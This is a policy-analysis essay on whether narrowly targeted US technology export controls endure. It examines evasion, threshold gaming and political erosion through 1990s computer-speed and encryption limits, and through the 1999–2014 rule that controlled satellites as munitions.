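# Do finely targeted technology controls last? Evidence from chips, computers, satellites and sanctions

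## How technology controls work and how they fail

An export control is a legal requirement to get a government's permission before sending a product, software or technical knowledge abroad. Governments use these controls to keep military technology from rivals. Much of that technology is "dual-use", meaning it also has civilian buyers, so nearly every control stops some harmless sales. A government can write a narrow rule based on one performance figure, one company or one kind of factory, or it can cut off a whole product category or country. The United States has tried both approaches, with computers, encryption and satellites in the 1990s, and more recently with Huawei, chipmaking machines, AI chips and most of the technology Russia might want to buy. Those cases can help settle whether narrow rules last once buyers look for ways around them and sellers press to have them changed.

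### The four lines

In the United States, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces most export controls. Its *Part 732*, the chapter of the regulations that explains exporters' duties step by step, begins with plain questions, four of which match the four lines a government can draw.

- **What is it?** BIS keeps a Commerce Control List, which sorts goods by technical description, often down to a number such as speed or precision. Anything the regulations cover but the list does not mention falls into a residual class called EAR99.
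- **Where is it going?** Each entry on the list gives a reason for control, such as national security or missile technology. The exporter looks up that reason and the destination on a chart of countries, and an X in the cell means a licence is necessary. Cuba, Iran, North Korea and Syria have separate embargo rules.
- **Who will receive it?** BIS publishes names. The best known set is the Entity List, organisations to which exports need a licence that BIS usually refuses.
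- **What will they do with it?** Exporters may not knowingly supply nuclear, missile, chemical or biological weapons work without permission, even with goods that appear on no list. A pump that can go freely to a brewery may need a licence if the buyer is building missiles.

A fifth question is about the conduct of people who finance or ship goods for a weapons project. Under the foreign direct product rule, US controls can also apply to items that a foreign company made abroad with US technology, software or equipment.

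Actual rules usually combine these lines. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), which eased the treatment of certain AI chips in January 2026, used all four. The chip had to fall below two performance limits, the shipment had to go from the United States to a user in China or Macau, the recipient had to screen its own customers, and the sale could not breach existing bans on particular users and uses.

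### Licences, and how officials read applications

When a control covers a sale, the exporter needs a licence unless an exception in the regulations applies. Officials assess the application under a licensing policy, which tells them how to treat applications of that kind. Under a presumption of denial, they refuse unless there is an exceptional reason to agree. Under case-by-case review, they weigh the particular product, buyer and purpose, and may approve or refuse. When BIS moved exports of space launch vehicles to case-by-case review, an official cautioned that "it's not an automatic approval" (Export Compliance Daily, *US Has Removed Big Barrier to Space Launch Vehicle Exports, Official Says*, 2025).

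A government can therefore loosen or tighten a control without changing what it covers. Under the January 2026 rule, the chips still needed a licence, but officials no longer had to presume denial. BIS expected about 100 more applications a year, because companies are more likely to apply when they have a chance of approval. So much of the effect of a presumption of denial does not show up in refusal statistics, because companies never apply for licences for most of the sales it prevents.

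### Narrow and blanket controls

A narrow control's reach depends on a precise line, such as a performance figure, a named company or a type of factory. A blanket control covers a whole product category or destination, with few exceptions. These are the ends of a scale, and each of the four lines can fall anywhere along it.

A limit on a chip's total processing performance, the US measure of its computing power, covers a narrow set of items. Controls on recipients can be as narrow as a single company. In 2016 the Obama administration put the Chinese telecoms company ZTE on the Entity List for re-exporting goods to Iran, and it came off the following year. Controls on military use are broader, but not blanket. BIS used to waive licences for dual-use sales to Chinese military firms if the goods were for non-military purposes, but later dropped the waiver, so specified goods need a licence whatever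 the firm says it will do with them, according to the Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* (2025). Controls on Russia are close to blanket. The law firm ArentFox Schiff describes the policy as generally one of denial, with individual review for matters like flight safety and humanitarian need.

A technology control can be narrow in the items it covers but apply to an entire country, which causes confusion. Steinfeld writes in *Chips, China and Choke Points* that US controls have historically covered as few technologies as possible, to spare American producers, and that the chip controls on China generally follow this principle. He also writes that they now cover virtually all of the flow of the most advanced chip technology to China. Both statements are true, because the controls single out particular technologies but apply to all of China. A company selling older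 chips therefore faces a targeted measure, while a Chinese AI laboratory faces something close to an embargo.

### "Small yard, high fence"

The best-known argument for narrow controls is *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan* (Sullivan, 2022). President Biden's national security adviser gave the speech at Georgetown University on 12 October, days after the administration restricted sales of advanced chips and chipmaking tools to China. He called the restrictions "carefully tailored" and described the principle behind them as "small yard, high fence", a phrase think tanks had used for years. The yard is the set of controlled technologies, and it should hold only chokepoints, which are things a rival needs and cannot easily get elsewhere. The fence is the strictness of the controls. Everything outside the yard stays open to trade.

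Sullivan had set a more ambitious goal a month before, in a speech to a technology summit on 16 September (Sullivan, 2022, *Remarks by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan*). He said the United States had previously used a "sliding scale", aiming to stay a couple of generations ahead of its competitors, but now had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in technologies such as advanced logic and memory chips. He named computing, biotechnology and clean energy as the most important families of technology, and praised the sweeping technology restrictions on Russia as proof of what controls could do.

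Triolo, in *Rethinking the "Small Yard, High Fence" Framework*, finds this contradictory, because a yard with three such families covers whole supply chains. That is a little unfair to Sullivan, who named the families mainly as places to invest and discussed export controls mostly under one of his four headings. The change of goal seems the bigger problem. Officials who want to stay two generations ahead can tell when a rule is sufficient, but if they want the largest possible lead, they will always find another item whose denial would add to it.

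### Three ways to fail

**Evasion** means breaking the rule, for instance by smuggling or lying about the buyer. The incentive is the higher price a banned buyer will pay. Suppose a machine sells for $100,000 on the open market and a banned buyer would pay $180,000. A middleman who can buy it legally can earn a premium of up to $80,000, which must cover false papers and a front company and still make the risk of prison worthwhile. Stricter enforcement raises his expenses and risk, but it also makes the machine scarcer in the banned country, which raises the price the buyer will pay. It deters him only if the expected penalty grows faster than the premium.

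The standard example comes from the Cold War. From 1949 to 1994, the United States, most of its NATO allies and Japan coordinated controls on the Soviet bloc through an informal committee called CoCom. According to the Takshashila Institution, an Indian policy research centre, Toshiba Machine of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway sold the Soviet Union nine precision milling machines in 1982 for about $17 million, disguised in the export documents as simpler equipment. Soviet shipyards used the technology to make quieter submarine propellers. Toshiba had at first refused the business but, according to *Hard Then, Harder Now* (Lind and Mastanduno, 2025), changed its mind after learning that French firms were already selling the Soviets similar machines.

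**Threshold gaming** means obeying the letter of a rule with a product or transaction that falls just outside it. If the limit is 100 units of performance, a product at 101 may be refused a licence, while one at 99 doesn't need a licence. The buyer loses only two units of performance and the seller keeps the sale, so any competent seller will build the product at 99. Buyers can also game thresholds. The Congressional Research Service reports that ChangXin Memory Technologies, a Chinese maker of memory chips, recalculated the features of its own chips so that they fell below the US limits of October 2022. Lists of named companies can be evaded in a similar way, because a listed company can dissolve and its owners can register a new one.

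Some of this may not count as failure. A seller who ships a product just under the limit has done what the government said was acceptable. The control has failed only if that product gives the buyer what the government meant to withhold, which usually happens when the limit is set on a convenient proxy for what matters.

**Political erosion** is the loosening, suspension or non-enforcement of a rule under pressure from industry, allies or the target country. The costs of a control fall on a few companies, which can calculate their lost sales and hire lobbyists to win them back. The benefit, a lower future military danger, is spread over the whole population, and nobody can see their share of it. Governments seldom repeal the rule. CoCom let members request exceptions, which ran into the thousands each year during the détente of the 1970s. The target country can also apply pressure. In July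 2025 BIS dropped a new licence requirement for chip-design software after China agreed to resume licensing rare earth magnets for American firms. Sometimes a government leaves a rule in place but does not enforce it. The law firm Pillsbury notes that a 2025 worldwide rule on AI chips was still legally in effect in May 2026, a year after the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce it.

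### Two predictions

Defenders of narrow rules expect them to last because fewer companies lose sales and lobby against them, allies give up little trade and so go along, and officials can police a short list properly. Lind and Mastanduno, who doubt that narrow rules stay narrow, accept all of this. By their account, CoCom worked reasonably well in the 1960s, when its members had settled on a small strategic list, and its worst crisis came when the United States imposed much broader restrictions. After Poland declared martial law in 1981, the United States imposed sanctions that also bound European companies supplying a Soviet gas pipeline. European governments told their firms to ignore the American embargo and honour the contracts.

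Critics reply that each fine distinction in the controls creates another way around them. The Congressional Research Service concludes that aiming controls at particular companies, technology levels and parts of the industry "has left gaps in controls and enabled corporate workarounds". The House Foreign Affairs Committee (2024) wanted the government to do much more to restrict Chinese commerce that threatens US security. It recommended a policy of denial for every item bound for China that the United States controls on national security grounds, according to *House 90-Day Review Report Calls for Win at All Costs Approach*, a summary by the law firm Kelley Drye. The committee cited evidence that in 2020 nearly all exports to China of goods on the control list went without a licence, and that BIS approved the great majority of requests where one was necessary.

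Lind and Mastanduno make a different criticism, which people sometimes mistake for a case for blanket controls. They think a small yard is the right aim and that governments cannot hold to it. They give three reasons, each with a Cold War precedent:

- A rival's civilian and military industries overlap, so the line between them keeps moving. In the late 1970s the Pentagon shifted its attention from finished products to the know-how behind them and drew up a list of fifteen broad areas of critical technology.
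- Governments reach for controls when they want to punish something. The Soviet army drove into Afghanistan in 1979 in trucks from a plant with Western equipment, and machinery that had seemed harmless became a scandal.
- Politicians gain by pointing at gaps, and no official wants to be the one who left a gap open. In the 1980s the Defense Department insisted on controlling personal computers that anyone could buy in a shop.

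US chip controls have so far widened since 2022. In October 2023 the Biden administration revised its chip limits and extended licence requirements to forty-three more countries, and in December 2024 it added high-bandwidth memory and twenty-four types of chipmaking tool. One former Biden official told Lind and Mastanduno of a daily fight to keep the controls narrow while the Defense Department and other agencies pushed to expand them. John Lee, in Fulcrum's *The "Small Yard, High Fence" Mirage*, notes that US officials had said older "legacy" chips didn't need to be restricted and that it was even desirable for China to keep making them, but the Commerce Department was soon surveying them as a national security matter.

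The two criticisms are connected, because much of the widening is a response to gaming. Sellers find a gap in the rules, officials revise the rules to close it, and the revised rules have gaps too. Gregory Allen, an industry analyst quoted by Lind and Mastanduno, thinks officials can't keep up, because companies look for loopholes every day and the government has updated the rules only about once a year.

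Cold War controls did not only widen over time. They seem to have widened when governments grew more alarmed and narrowed when alarm eased. CoCom's controls expanded after the Korean War broke out and again after the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan. In between, Washington deferred for a long time to its allies' wish for a short list of controlled goods, and a decade of exceptions followed. More recently, the second Trump administration tightened some chip controls and loosened others within its first year.

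The Takshashila Institution essay offers a rival explanation, arguing that a control works when the countries imposing it hold most of the supply chain and cooperate with one another, as the nuclear suppliers did over uranium enrichment after India's 1974 test. If so, breadth would hardly matter, and a narrow rule on something only three companies make could easily outlast a broad rule on something anyone can make. Any comparison between narrow and blanket controls has to account for supply-chain share and cooperation.

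### Measuring how long a control holds

Four measures make cases from different decades roughly comparable.

The time to the first workaround runs from the day a rule takes effect to the first product, shipment or corporate restructuring that gets around it. For threshold gaming, the date is usually easy to find because companies announce their products. For smuggling, only the first *known* case can be dated, and it may be discovered late. The Toshiba machines went to the Soviet Union in 1982, but Lind and Mastanduno date the American discovery of the new propellers to 1987.

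Technology gets past controls both legally and illegally. Goods move legally under licences and waivers, when they fall below the control threshold, and in the weeks before a rule takes effect. To prevent stockpiling, BIS made its 2022 chip rules enforceable before the public comment period had closed, according to *Export Controls* (2024), a report by GAO, Congress's audit office. But buyers can still stockpile if allied governments announce matching rules later, as Chinese chipmakers did with lithography machines, which print circuits onto silicon. Company accounts and customs records give decent figures for legal leakage. Estimates of smuggling need wide margins of error because they rest on court cases, unusual trade flows and reporters' interviews.

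Any measure of the time to a control's first amendment should also record whether the amendment tightened or loosened the control. Tightening is evidence for the critics' prediction that controls widen, while loosening is evidence of erosion. Changes in licensing policy and announcements of non-enforcement should count as amendments, since either can make a rule ineffective without changing its wording.

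The hardest thing to know is what the target would have had without the rule, and forty-five years of experience with CoCom did little to settle it. Maurice Mountain, who ran the Pentagon's export control effort, estimated in 1978 that controls on electronics had contributed to an American lead of two to five years. Using documents that a KGB officer had passed to the West, the Pentagon later calculated that Soviet acquisition of Western technology had cut the American lead in microelectronics from ten to twelve years in the mid-1970s to four to six a decade later. The two figures for the 1970s are hard to reconcile unless they measure different things, and both come from a department with a stake in the answer. Soviet factory managers also had quotas to meet and little reason to risk new methods. In one plant they made British suppliers rewrite the instruction "open valve A" to specify both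 hands and three turns counterclockwise. Lind and Mastanduno conclude that such problems within the Soviet economy held it back more than the embargo did.

Targets also react to controls, and it is hard to separate their reactions from what they would have done anyway. The Takshashila Institution essay says the American embargo of 1950 pushed China towards the Soviet Union, which then supplied 156 major industrial projects, but China had signed its alliance with Moscow in February of that year, months before the embargo. Triolo holds that US chip controls sped up Chinese investment in domestic substitutes. They very likely did, but China had adopted a plan for a world-leading chip industry in 2014, well before the controls. He also complains that former officials cannot say what the controls have slowed, but his own claim about what they sped up likewise depends on what would have happened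 without them.

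## Speed limits on computers and key-length limits on encryption in the 1990s

At the start of the 1990s there were few supercomputers, and American companies had made most of them, so a government that wanted to keep them out of foreign weapons laboratories had few sales to watch. The United States set its limit for exports by speed, measured in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS). According to *High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (McLoughlin and Fergusson, 2006), a history written for Congress, any computer above 195 MTOPS needed an export licence in 1992. Ten years later the limit for China and Russia was 190,000 MTOPS.

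### Four tiers, two kinds of buyer

*Revisions to the Export Administration Regulations* (1996), issued by BIS's forerunner, the Bureau of Export Administration, sorted every country into four tiers. Tier 1, mainly Western Europe and Japan, could buy computers of any speed. Tier 2, which included South Korea, South-East Asia and most of Latin America, could buy computers of up to 10,000 MTOPS without a licence. Tier 4 held states that Washington accused of supporting terrorism, such as Iran and North Korea, which could buy essentially nothing.

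Most of the later argument was about tier 3, some fifty countries including China, Russia, India, Pakistan and Israel. A civilian buyer there could buy a computer of up to 7,000 MTOPS without a licence. For a military buyer, or anyone working on missiles or on nuclear, chemical or biological weapons, the limit was 2,000. The rule gives the example of a 5,000 MTOPS graphics workstation, which could go to a civilian firm in India without a licence but not to an Indian missile laboratory.

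Officials chose the 7,000 figure because they expected computers of that speed to be widely available within two years, and they wanted a rule that would stay useful for 18 to 24 months. The limit stayed at 7,000 for three and a half years, then rose five times in less than three years. The table gives the speed, in MTOPS, above which a sale to a tier 3 country needed a licence.

| Date | Civilian buyers | Military buyers |
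|---|---|---|
| January 1996 | 7,000 | 2,000 |
| August 1999 | 12,300 | 2,000 |
| January 2000 | 12,300 | 6,500 |
| February 2000 (announced) | 20,000 | 12,500 |
| August 2000 (announced) | 28,000 | 28,000 |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | 85,000 |
| March 2002 | 190,000 | 190,000 |
| April 2006 | New measure replaces MTOPS | New measure replaces MTOPS |

The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revision of High Performance Computer Licensing Policy* (1999) called machines of 6,500 MTOPS or less "uncontrollable" because shops everywhere sold them. The Bureau's *Revisions to License Exception CTP* (2000) dropped the separate military limit. That limit had rested on a judgement, which agencies no longer held, that eight-processor machines were harder than four-processor machines to get or to assemble from smaller ones. Known weapons programmes still needed a licence for machines below the common limit.

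### Faster processors and linked machines

Ordinary processors kept catching up with the limit. GAO reported that in August 2000 the fastest mass-market processor rated between 3,000 and 4,000 MTOPS, and that a chip of 6,100 was due that autumn. A computer with four of the new chips would reach about 24,000, exceeding the limit of 20,000 that officials had announced in February. Manufacturers also expected an eight-processor machine of 26,000 MTOPS to be common by early 2001, so officials set the next limit just above that, at 28,000. It lasted about five months. McLoughlin and Fergusson report that by 2004 new desktop computers ranged from 6,000 to 12,000 MTOPS. Under the 1996 rule, exporting some of those desktops to civilian buyers in China would have required a licence.

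The second problem was clustering, in which a user splits a large calculation among several cheap computers and combines the results over a network. Each machine was under the speed limit, so none of the sales needed a licence. Exporters could not use this exemption if they knew that a customer meant to combine machines to exceed the limit, but a laboratory buying personal computers from local dealers had no reason to tell them its plans.

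In May 1999 a technical committee advising the Commerce Department reported that people had built clusters of about 70,000 MTOPS from off-the-shelf parts. That speed was two and a half times the limit the President announced in August 2000. Lawrence Livermore, one of the American nuclear weapons laboratories, confirmed the committee's report in February 2000. GAO printed a photograph of a cluster at a research centre in India, a tier 3 country, and found that an Indian facility on the Entity List was advertising its own cluster design. This was threshold gaming by buyers, who needed only ordinary goods from sellers.

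The 70,000 figure can overstate how useful clusters were in practice. Officials at Los Alamos, another weapons laboratory, told GAO that running a cluster was harder than building one. Without a manufacturer's software, staff had to schedule hundreds of jobs and manage the flow of data by hand. Clusters also do poorly on calculations whose parts must often wait for one another's results, because much of the time is spent on network communication. In October 2001 a Defense Department analysis concluded that a cluster could not match the capability of a single high-performance machine. The State Department nevertheless told GAO in 2002 that clustering had made effective control impossible, and the policy followed State's view.

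MTOPS was also a poor measure of useful computing power. It depended heavily on a processor's clock rate and ignored how fast a machine could fetch data from memory or pass it between components. Officials, company representatives and academics who met in December 1997 found that actual performance could differ from the rating by a factor of two, and they expected the gap to widen.

### Congress writes the limit into law

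The first known evasion came within two years of the 1996 rule. After the United States refused several requests to export computers for Russian nuclear work, Russia got round the licence rules to obtain sixteen IBM machines. It installed them at Arzamas-16, where Soviet scientists had designed the hydrogen bomb. The United States demanded them back, and after two years of negotiation Russia agreed to move them to a new commercial computing centre in the same town. In China, an army-run weapons research institute acquired a Sun Microsystems computer, allegedly through a distributor in Hong Kong. That computer went back to the United States in November 1997.

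In April 1997 the Wisconsin Project on Nuclear Arms Control, a research group that tracks weapons technology, asked Congress to require licences for every computer above 2,000 MTOPS going to tier 3 countries. The House voted for the requirement and the Senate against it, both by large margins. The group's *New U.S. Controls on Supercomputers* describes the compromise that followed and the efforts of the computer industry, Vice President Gore and the national security adviser, Samuel Berger, to stop it. President Clinton signed the compromise into law on 18 November 1997 as part of the annual defence bill.

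Under the new law, an exporter had to notify the Commerce Department before sending any computer above 2,000 MTOPS to tier 3. Five agencies then had ten days to object, and if any of them did, the exporter needed a licence. Until then, exporters themselves had decided whether a buyer was eligible, according to the Arms Control Association's *Supercomputer Export Controls Strengthened* (1997). The Commerce Department also had to verify each computer after delivery. The President could raise the 2,000 MTOPS threshold only 180 days after sending Congress a report on foreign supply, military uses and the effect on national security. He could not remove China or Russia from the list of countries.

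The notices seem to have been worth having. William Reinsch, the Commerce official in charge, had testified that companies were exporting only about two such computers a week, though Berger had warned of a "bureaucratic logjam". At a later U.S. House hearing, a speaker cited a GAO finding that more than a tenth of the notices had led the government to demand a formal licence application.

The checks after delivery went worse. China allowed none until 1998 and dictated the schedule after that. By January 2002, about 700 checks were outstanding, some of them for computers no longer fast enough to be worth controlling.

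Reinsch had predicted that the new law would soon look absurd, the Wisconsin Project on Nuclear Arms Control reported. He was right about the waiting period, at least, which applied to increases in the notice level but not the licence level. On 30 August 2000 Clinton reported to Congress that the notice level would rise from 12,500 to 28,000. The change took effect on 26 February 2001, when the licence level had already been 85,000 for five weeks. Another increase replaced the 28,000 notice level about three weeks later.

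By then, Congress had cut the wait from 180 days to 60, not counting days when either chamber had adjourned, in an October 2000 amendment reproduced in the U.S. Code. Computer exporters supported the change, according to the record of a U.S. Senate hearing. The administration had already asked for a wait of 30 to 60 days in 1997.

The rest of the statute was much harder to remove than the number in it. As he left office, Clinton said he favoured ending the computer controls but had to keep them because the law required it. In May 2003 the House voted 217 to 207 against repeal. The Federal Register's *Implementation of New Formula for Calculating Computer Performance* (2006) replaced MTOPS with "adjusted peak performance", which counts additions and multiplications on numbers at least 64 bits long, the kind of arithmetic that scientific simulation uses. The President still had to report to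 Congress when he changed the level, and GAO's *President's Justification of the High Performance Computer Control Threshold* (2006) found that his latest report did not fully meet the law's requirements. The duty still existed in 2017, when President Trump delegated it to his Commerce Secretary.

### Encryption

Encryption scrambles a message with a secret number called a key. The longer the key, the longer an outsider needs to find it by trying every possibility, and each extra bit doubles the work. A 56-bit key has 65,536 times as many possible values as a 40-bit key, so a machine that needs three days to try every 56-bit key can try every 40-bit key in about four seconds.

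American officials limited the length of encryption keys in exported products so that intelligence agencies could keep reading foreign messages. In the standard account, companies could export mass-market software with keys of up to 40 bits for most of the 1990s, and then up to 56 bits. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, built a machine that found a 56-bit key in days. In January 2000 the government lifted the length limit for most commercial products.

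Clinton attempted a compromise in his 1996 order on encryption exports, which referred to promoting both strong encryption and a "key recovery management infrastructure". This infrastructure would let someone other than the user recover the key and let officials obtain it lawfully, which gave foreign customers an obvious reason to prefer products without key recovery.

Like the computer limit, the encryption limit was a fixed number that cheaper computing made obsolete, but it affected buyers differently. A Chinese university that could not buy a 10,000 MTOPS machine could still do useful work on a slower one. A foreign bank that bought software with 40-bit keys got encryption that both criminals and the National Security Agency could break, and it became easier to break every year although the rule did not change. The bank could instead buy stronger encryption elsewhere or have its programmers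 write it. The Takshashila Institution essay attributes the policy's collapse to ciphers being mathematics that any competent programmer can implement.

The export rule continued to cause harm after the government dropped it. Software makers had built weak "export-grade" options into their products so that American and foreign computers could communicate, and many never removed them. In 2015 researchers disclosed FREAK, a flaw that let an attacker positioned between a web browser and a website make them use an export-grade key, then break the key and read the traffic. The users at risk included Americans, whom the rule was never meant to restrict.

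### Lobbying or adjustment?

Agencies disagreed about what made a computer "widely available". In testimony in 2000, GAO complained that it could not assess the 1999 increase in the MTOPS limit because neither law nor regulation defined that phrase or "uncontrollable". Whether it is fair to say, as people usually do, that industry wore down a narrow rule depends on what "widely available" means.

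GAO preferred the legal test of foreign availability, which is whether a restricted country can get comparable machines, in sufficient quantity, from sellers outside the United States. In September 1998 GAO found that tier 3 countries could not get such machines above 2,000 MTOPS. Subsidiaries of American companies dominated the overseas market and had to follow American rules, and Japan and Germany had similar controls. American manufacturers could not name one sale in tier 3 that they had lost to a foreign competitor. The Commerce Department called the test a Cold War concept that made little sense in a global market. The Arms Control and Disarmament Agency observed that the United States was helping to create foreign availability by exporting the computers and their parts.

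GAO's test seems right for expensive servers that a few companies sell in small numbers, and Commerce's seems right for chips made by the tens of thousands a month. If so, the 1996 limit for civilian buyers was too high when officials set it. The rule had just opened the range between 2,000 and 7,000 MTOPS to civilian buyers when federal authorities investigated IBM and Silicon Graphics for allegedly shipping computers in that range to nuclear weapons sites in Russia and China.

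The increases of 2000 look more like correct adjustments, because chips were about to pass the old limits. The official justification was still weak. The August report covered 22 military uses of computers at those speeds, while a government-sponsored study had listed 172. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Implementation of Presidential Announcement of January 10, 2001* (2001) cited clustering as a reason for raising the limit to 85,000, which was at least close to the speed of clusters people had built.

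The jump in the limit to 190,000 MTOPS is the best evidence for lobbying. It began with an August 2001 letter from an industry group, the Computer Coalition for Responsible Exports. The President's report to Congress that December named ten companies that would be selling servers with 32 Intel Itanium processors in early 2002. Such servers could approach 190,000 MTOPS. GAO contacted all ten companies and found that only Unisys was making one in May 2002. Commerce officials said they had not studied foreign availability because industry had made its case informally. Little trade was at stake. In 2001 the Commerce Department received sixteen licence applications for computers at or above 85,000 MTOPS and approved fifteen.

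The rule announced in the Federal Register (2002) nonetheless cited the "widespread availability of computers". It also raised the American limit well above the 28,000 still used by the other members of the Wassenaar Arrangement, the looser successor to CoCom. The members agreed to a higher limit that December, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *High Performance Computer Update* (2003) records the matching change to the American control list.

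Computer sellers lobbied over the speed limits by forecasting what the market would offer. To keep a limit ahead of the market, the government had to know which computers would be on sale in six months, and the sellers knew this best. Senior officials told GAO that Commerce lacked the resources to check the sellers' forecasts.

### What the controls delayed

In June 1998 the Energy Department concluded that fast computers would help China's nuclear programme more than any other country's, particularly under a test ban, because designers with data from past tests can run simulations instead of setting off new explosions. India and Pakistan had tested weapons that May, and the department thought their new data would let them make better use of machines of 1,000 to 4,000 MTOPS. None of these countries could easily build substitutes. China's own supercomputers started at about 2,500 MTOPS and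 relied on American technology. One Energy Department official said Russia had never built a computer faster than 2,000 MTOPS, and observers put the country three to ten years behind the West.

These were real shortages, and the Russian effort to get sixteen IBM machines suggests that the controls withheld something valuable, but this evidence doesn't show how many years the controls delayed any weapon. In 1998 GAO asked the Defense Department to work out which countries could use which computers for what purposes, and the department had not done so by 2002. After the last increase in the speed limit, there was probably little left to protect, since machines at or below 190,000 MTOPS met 98 percent of the Pentagon's own computing needs.

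The benefit of limiting encryption key lengths would have been being able to read foreign messages for some extra years. How large that benefit was is not public, and anyone with a serious secret could use a stronger cipher.

James Lewis argues in *H200*, an essay he republished during the debate over selling AI chips to China, that the whole effort was a mistake. He says that buyers got round the computer limits by combining slower chips, that the limits needed constant revision, and that the pressure encouraged China to build its own chip industry. He writes that encryption controls let foreign software companies displace American ones until Washington removed the restrictions, and that American firms then became dominant. He accepts that controls can make a rival's programmes more expensive and its products less capable, but not by enough to justify the damage.

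The evidence supports Lewis on clustering and revision. His account of the harm to American business fits encryption much better than computers. Computer manufacturers told GAO in 1998 that they had lost no sales to foreign rivals in the restricted countries. China was also building supercomputers before the last rounds of the dispute, so it is hard to say how much of its later investment the controls caused. The few controls he considers successful, such as those on designs for military jet engine parts, covered the know-how to make something as much as the finished product, and a laboratory can't get that know-how by buying ordinary computers and wiring them together.

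## The blanket control on US satellites, 1999 to 2014

American satellite makers got into trouble in the 1990s for sharing know-how about rockets. From 1988 the United States let them launch on Chinese rockets, though after the Tiananmen Square killings each launch needed a presidential waiver. The State Department had controlled commercial satellites as arms for most of the time since 1976, but in 1996 the Clinton administration moved communications satellites to the Commerce Department's list of dual-use goods, as Hoffner recounts in *The Myth of “ITAR-Free”* (2020), a paper for a Washington think tank.

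In 1996 a Chinese rocket failed while carrying Intelsat 708, a satellite built by the American company Loral. An insurance broker wanted an explanation before it would cover more launches, so the Chinese launch company set up a review committee that included engineers from Loral and its rival Hughes. No US official took part. The engineers disputed the Chinese diagnosis and named two other possible faults, and the Defense Department concluded that they had very likely led China to the actual fault. The same knowledge can make a ballistic missile more reliable. According to the Congressional Research Service's *China*, a chronology of the affair, China had three failed launches between 1992 and 1996, then 28 successes in a row. Loral later settled for $20 million, and Hughes and Boeing for $32 million.

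Congress responded with a law about satellites, although the breach concerned rockets. The companies' advice had broken existing rules, because their satellite licences never covered rocket data, but several members of Congress blamed the 1996 transfer. Congress passed *Public Law 105-261, Strom Thurmond NDAA for FY 1999* in October 1998, more than two months before the House committee investigating the affair approved its report.

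From 15 March 1999, the law put all satellites and "related items", including fuel, test equipment and replacement parts, on the US Munitions List. The State Department controls that list under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR). Defense Department monitors also had to watch every launch of an American satellite abroad, at the exporter's expense, unless a NATO member or other major ally was launching it. Unlike the 1997 computer law, which let the President raise the speed limit, the satellite law gave him no way to take satellites or related items off the munitions list.

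### A munitions licence for every part

No other spacefaring country treated all commercial satellites and their parts as munitions, according to the Departments of Defense and State's *Risk Assessment of United States Space Export Control Policy* (2012). An American company needed a munitions licence to export any part it had modified in any way for a satellite, even to a close ally. A European company that built the part into its own satellite then needed American permission to sell the satellite. The Commerce Department's rules normally allow a foreign product to be resold without permission if controlled American content makes up less than a quarter of its value, but the rules for munitions have no such allowance.

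An American company also needed a technical assistance agreement from the State Department before it could begin technical discussions with a foreign customer or bid for its contract. Insurance was another difficulty, because most satellite insurers were in London and needed to see technical details.

In 2011 the Defense Department reviewed 1,935 licences for satellite parts going to 36 friendly countries. It approved 95.7 percent without conditions and refused or returned only 0.3 percent, about six licences.

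The monitoring rules were just as indiscriminate. At Russian launch sites, American companies had to guard a table made to hold the satellite, even after the satellite was on the rocket. The law did not require anyone to monitor discussions between American and Russian engineers about adapting a Russian engine for a new American rocket, although the departments considered those discussions a greater risk.

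### What the rule cost

The best evidence on costs is a mandatory government survey, which 202 of 274 space companies and business units answered. The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Defense Industrial Base Assessment* (2007) used it to estimate that the munitions rules cost companies $2.35 billion in foreign sales from 2003 to 2006, about 1 percent of the industry's revenue. Refusals explain little of the lost sales, since officials turned down only 0.8 to 1.4 percent of applications each year. Companies mainly blamed delay, and the average wait for a technical assistance agreement rose from 52 days in 2003 to 106 in 2006.

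Compliance cost small suppliers the most relative to their foreign sales. In 2006, compliance costs were 1.1 percent of foreign sales for prime contractors, which sell complete satellites and services, and 7.7 percent for companies at the bottom of the supply chain. Prime contractors had $16.6 million in foreign sales for each export control employee they paid, compared with $1.3 million for bottom-tier suppliers.

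In the Bureau of Industry and Security's *U.S. Space Industry “Deep Dive” Assessment* (2014), 336 organisations said they avoided exporting space products that fell under the munitions rules. One large company turned away a Canadian order for satellite magnets because it could not be sure whether the rules covered them. About a third of the 995 exporters in the survey lost sales between 2009 and 2012. These lost sales totalled $988 million to $2 billion, though most of the exporters affected put their own loss below $2 million.

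The Aerospace Industries Association, the industry's trade body, estimated in *AIA Welcomes Export Control Review of Space Systems and Components* that the controls cost manufacturers $21 billion from 1999 to 2009 and eliminated about 9,000 jobs a year. At the rate the Air Force study found, the loss over those eleven years would be about $6.5 billion. That study left out contracts companies never had a chance to pursue, so its figure may be too low, but none of its respondents reported laying anyone off because of export controls.

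People arguing for reform usually cited the fall in the American share of the satellite market, but the figures varied by source. The trade association told Congress that the share had fallen from about 70 percent to 25 percent, according to SatNews (2009). In *Satellite Export Control Rules must be updated*, the association gave 73 and 27 percent. The Space Review's 2006 essay *The effects of export control on the space industry* reported a fall from 83 percent to 50 percent. The Air Force study contains three more sets of figures.

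| Source | What it counts | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air Force Research Laboratory | Revenue from making satellites | 63% (1996–98) | 42% (2002–06) |
| Air Force Research Laboratory | Commercial communications satellites launched | 84% (1994–98) | 65% (2002–06) |
| Air Force Research Laboratory | The same, geostationary only | 72% (1994–98) | 62% (2002–06) |
| The Space Review | Commercial satellite manufacturing | 83% (average before 1999) | 50% (after 1999) |
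| SatNews | Export market, per the trade association | About 70% (1995) | 25% (2005) |

The American share falls in every version of the figures, but Hoffner doubts that the munitions rules caused much of the fall. Makers record revenue in the year of launch, often three years or more after the order, so many of the satellites in the pre-1999 figures were ordered in the early 1990s, when the State Department also controlled them as munitions. The telecoms crash also came soon after the 1999 change. It would have lowered the American share only if it hurt American makers more than others, which is plausible because American satellite operators such as Iridium and Globalstar went bankrupt.

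Hoffner also points out that the American share of revenue was back to 69 percent in 2013, while the munitions rules still applied. This is probably weaker evidence than he thinks, because the revenue figures include satellites built for governments, and the Pentagon buys American whatever the export rules are. Neither the fall nor the recovery in the American share therefore reliably measures foreign sales.

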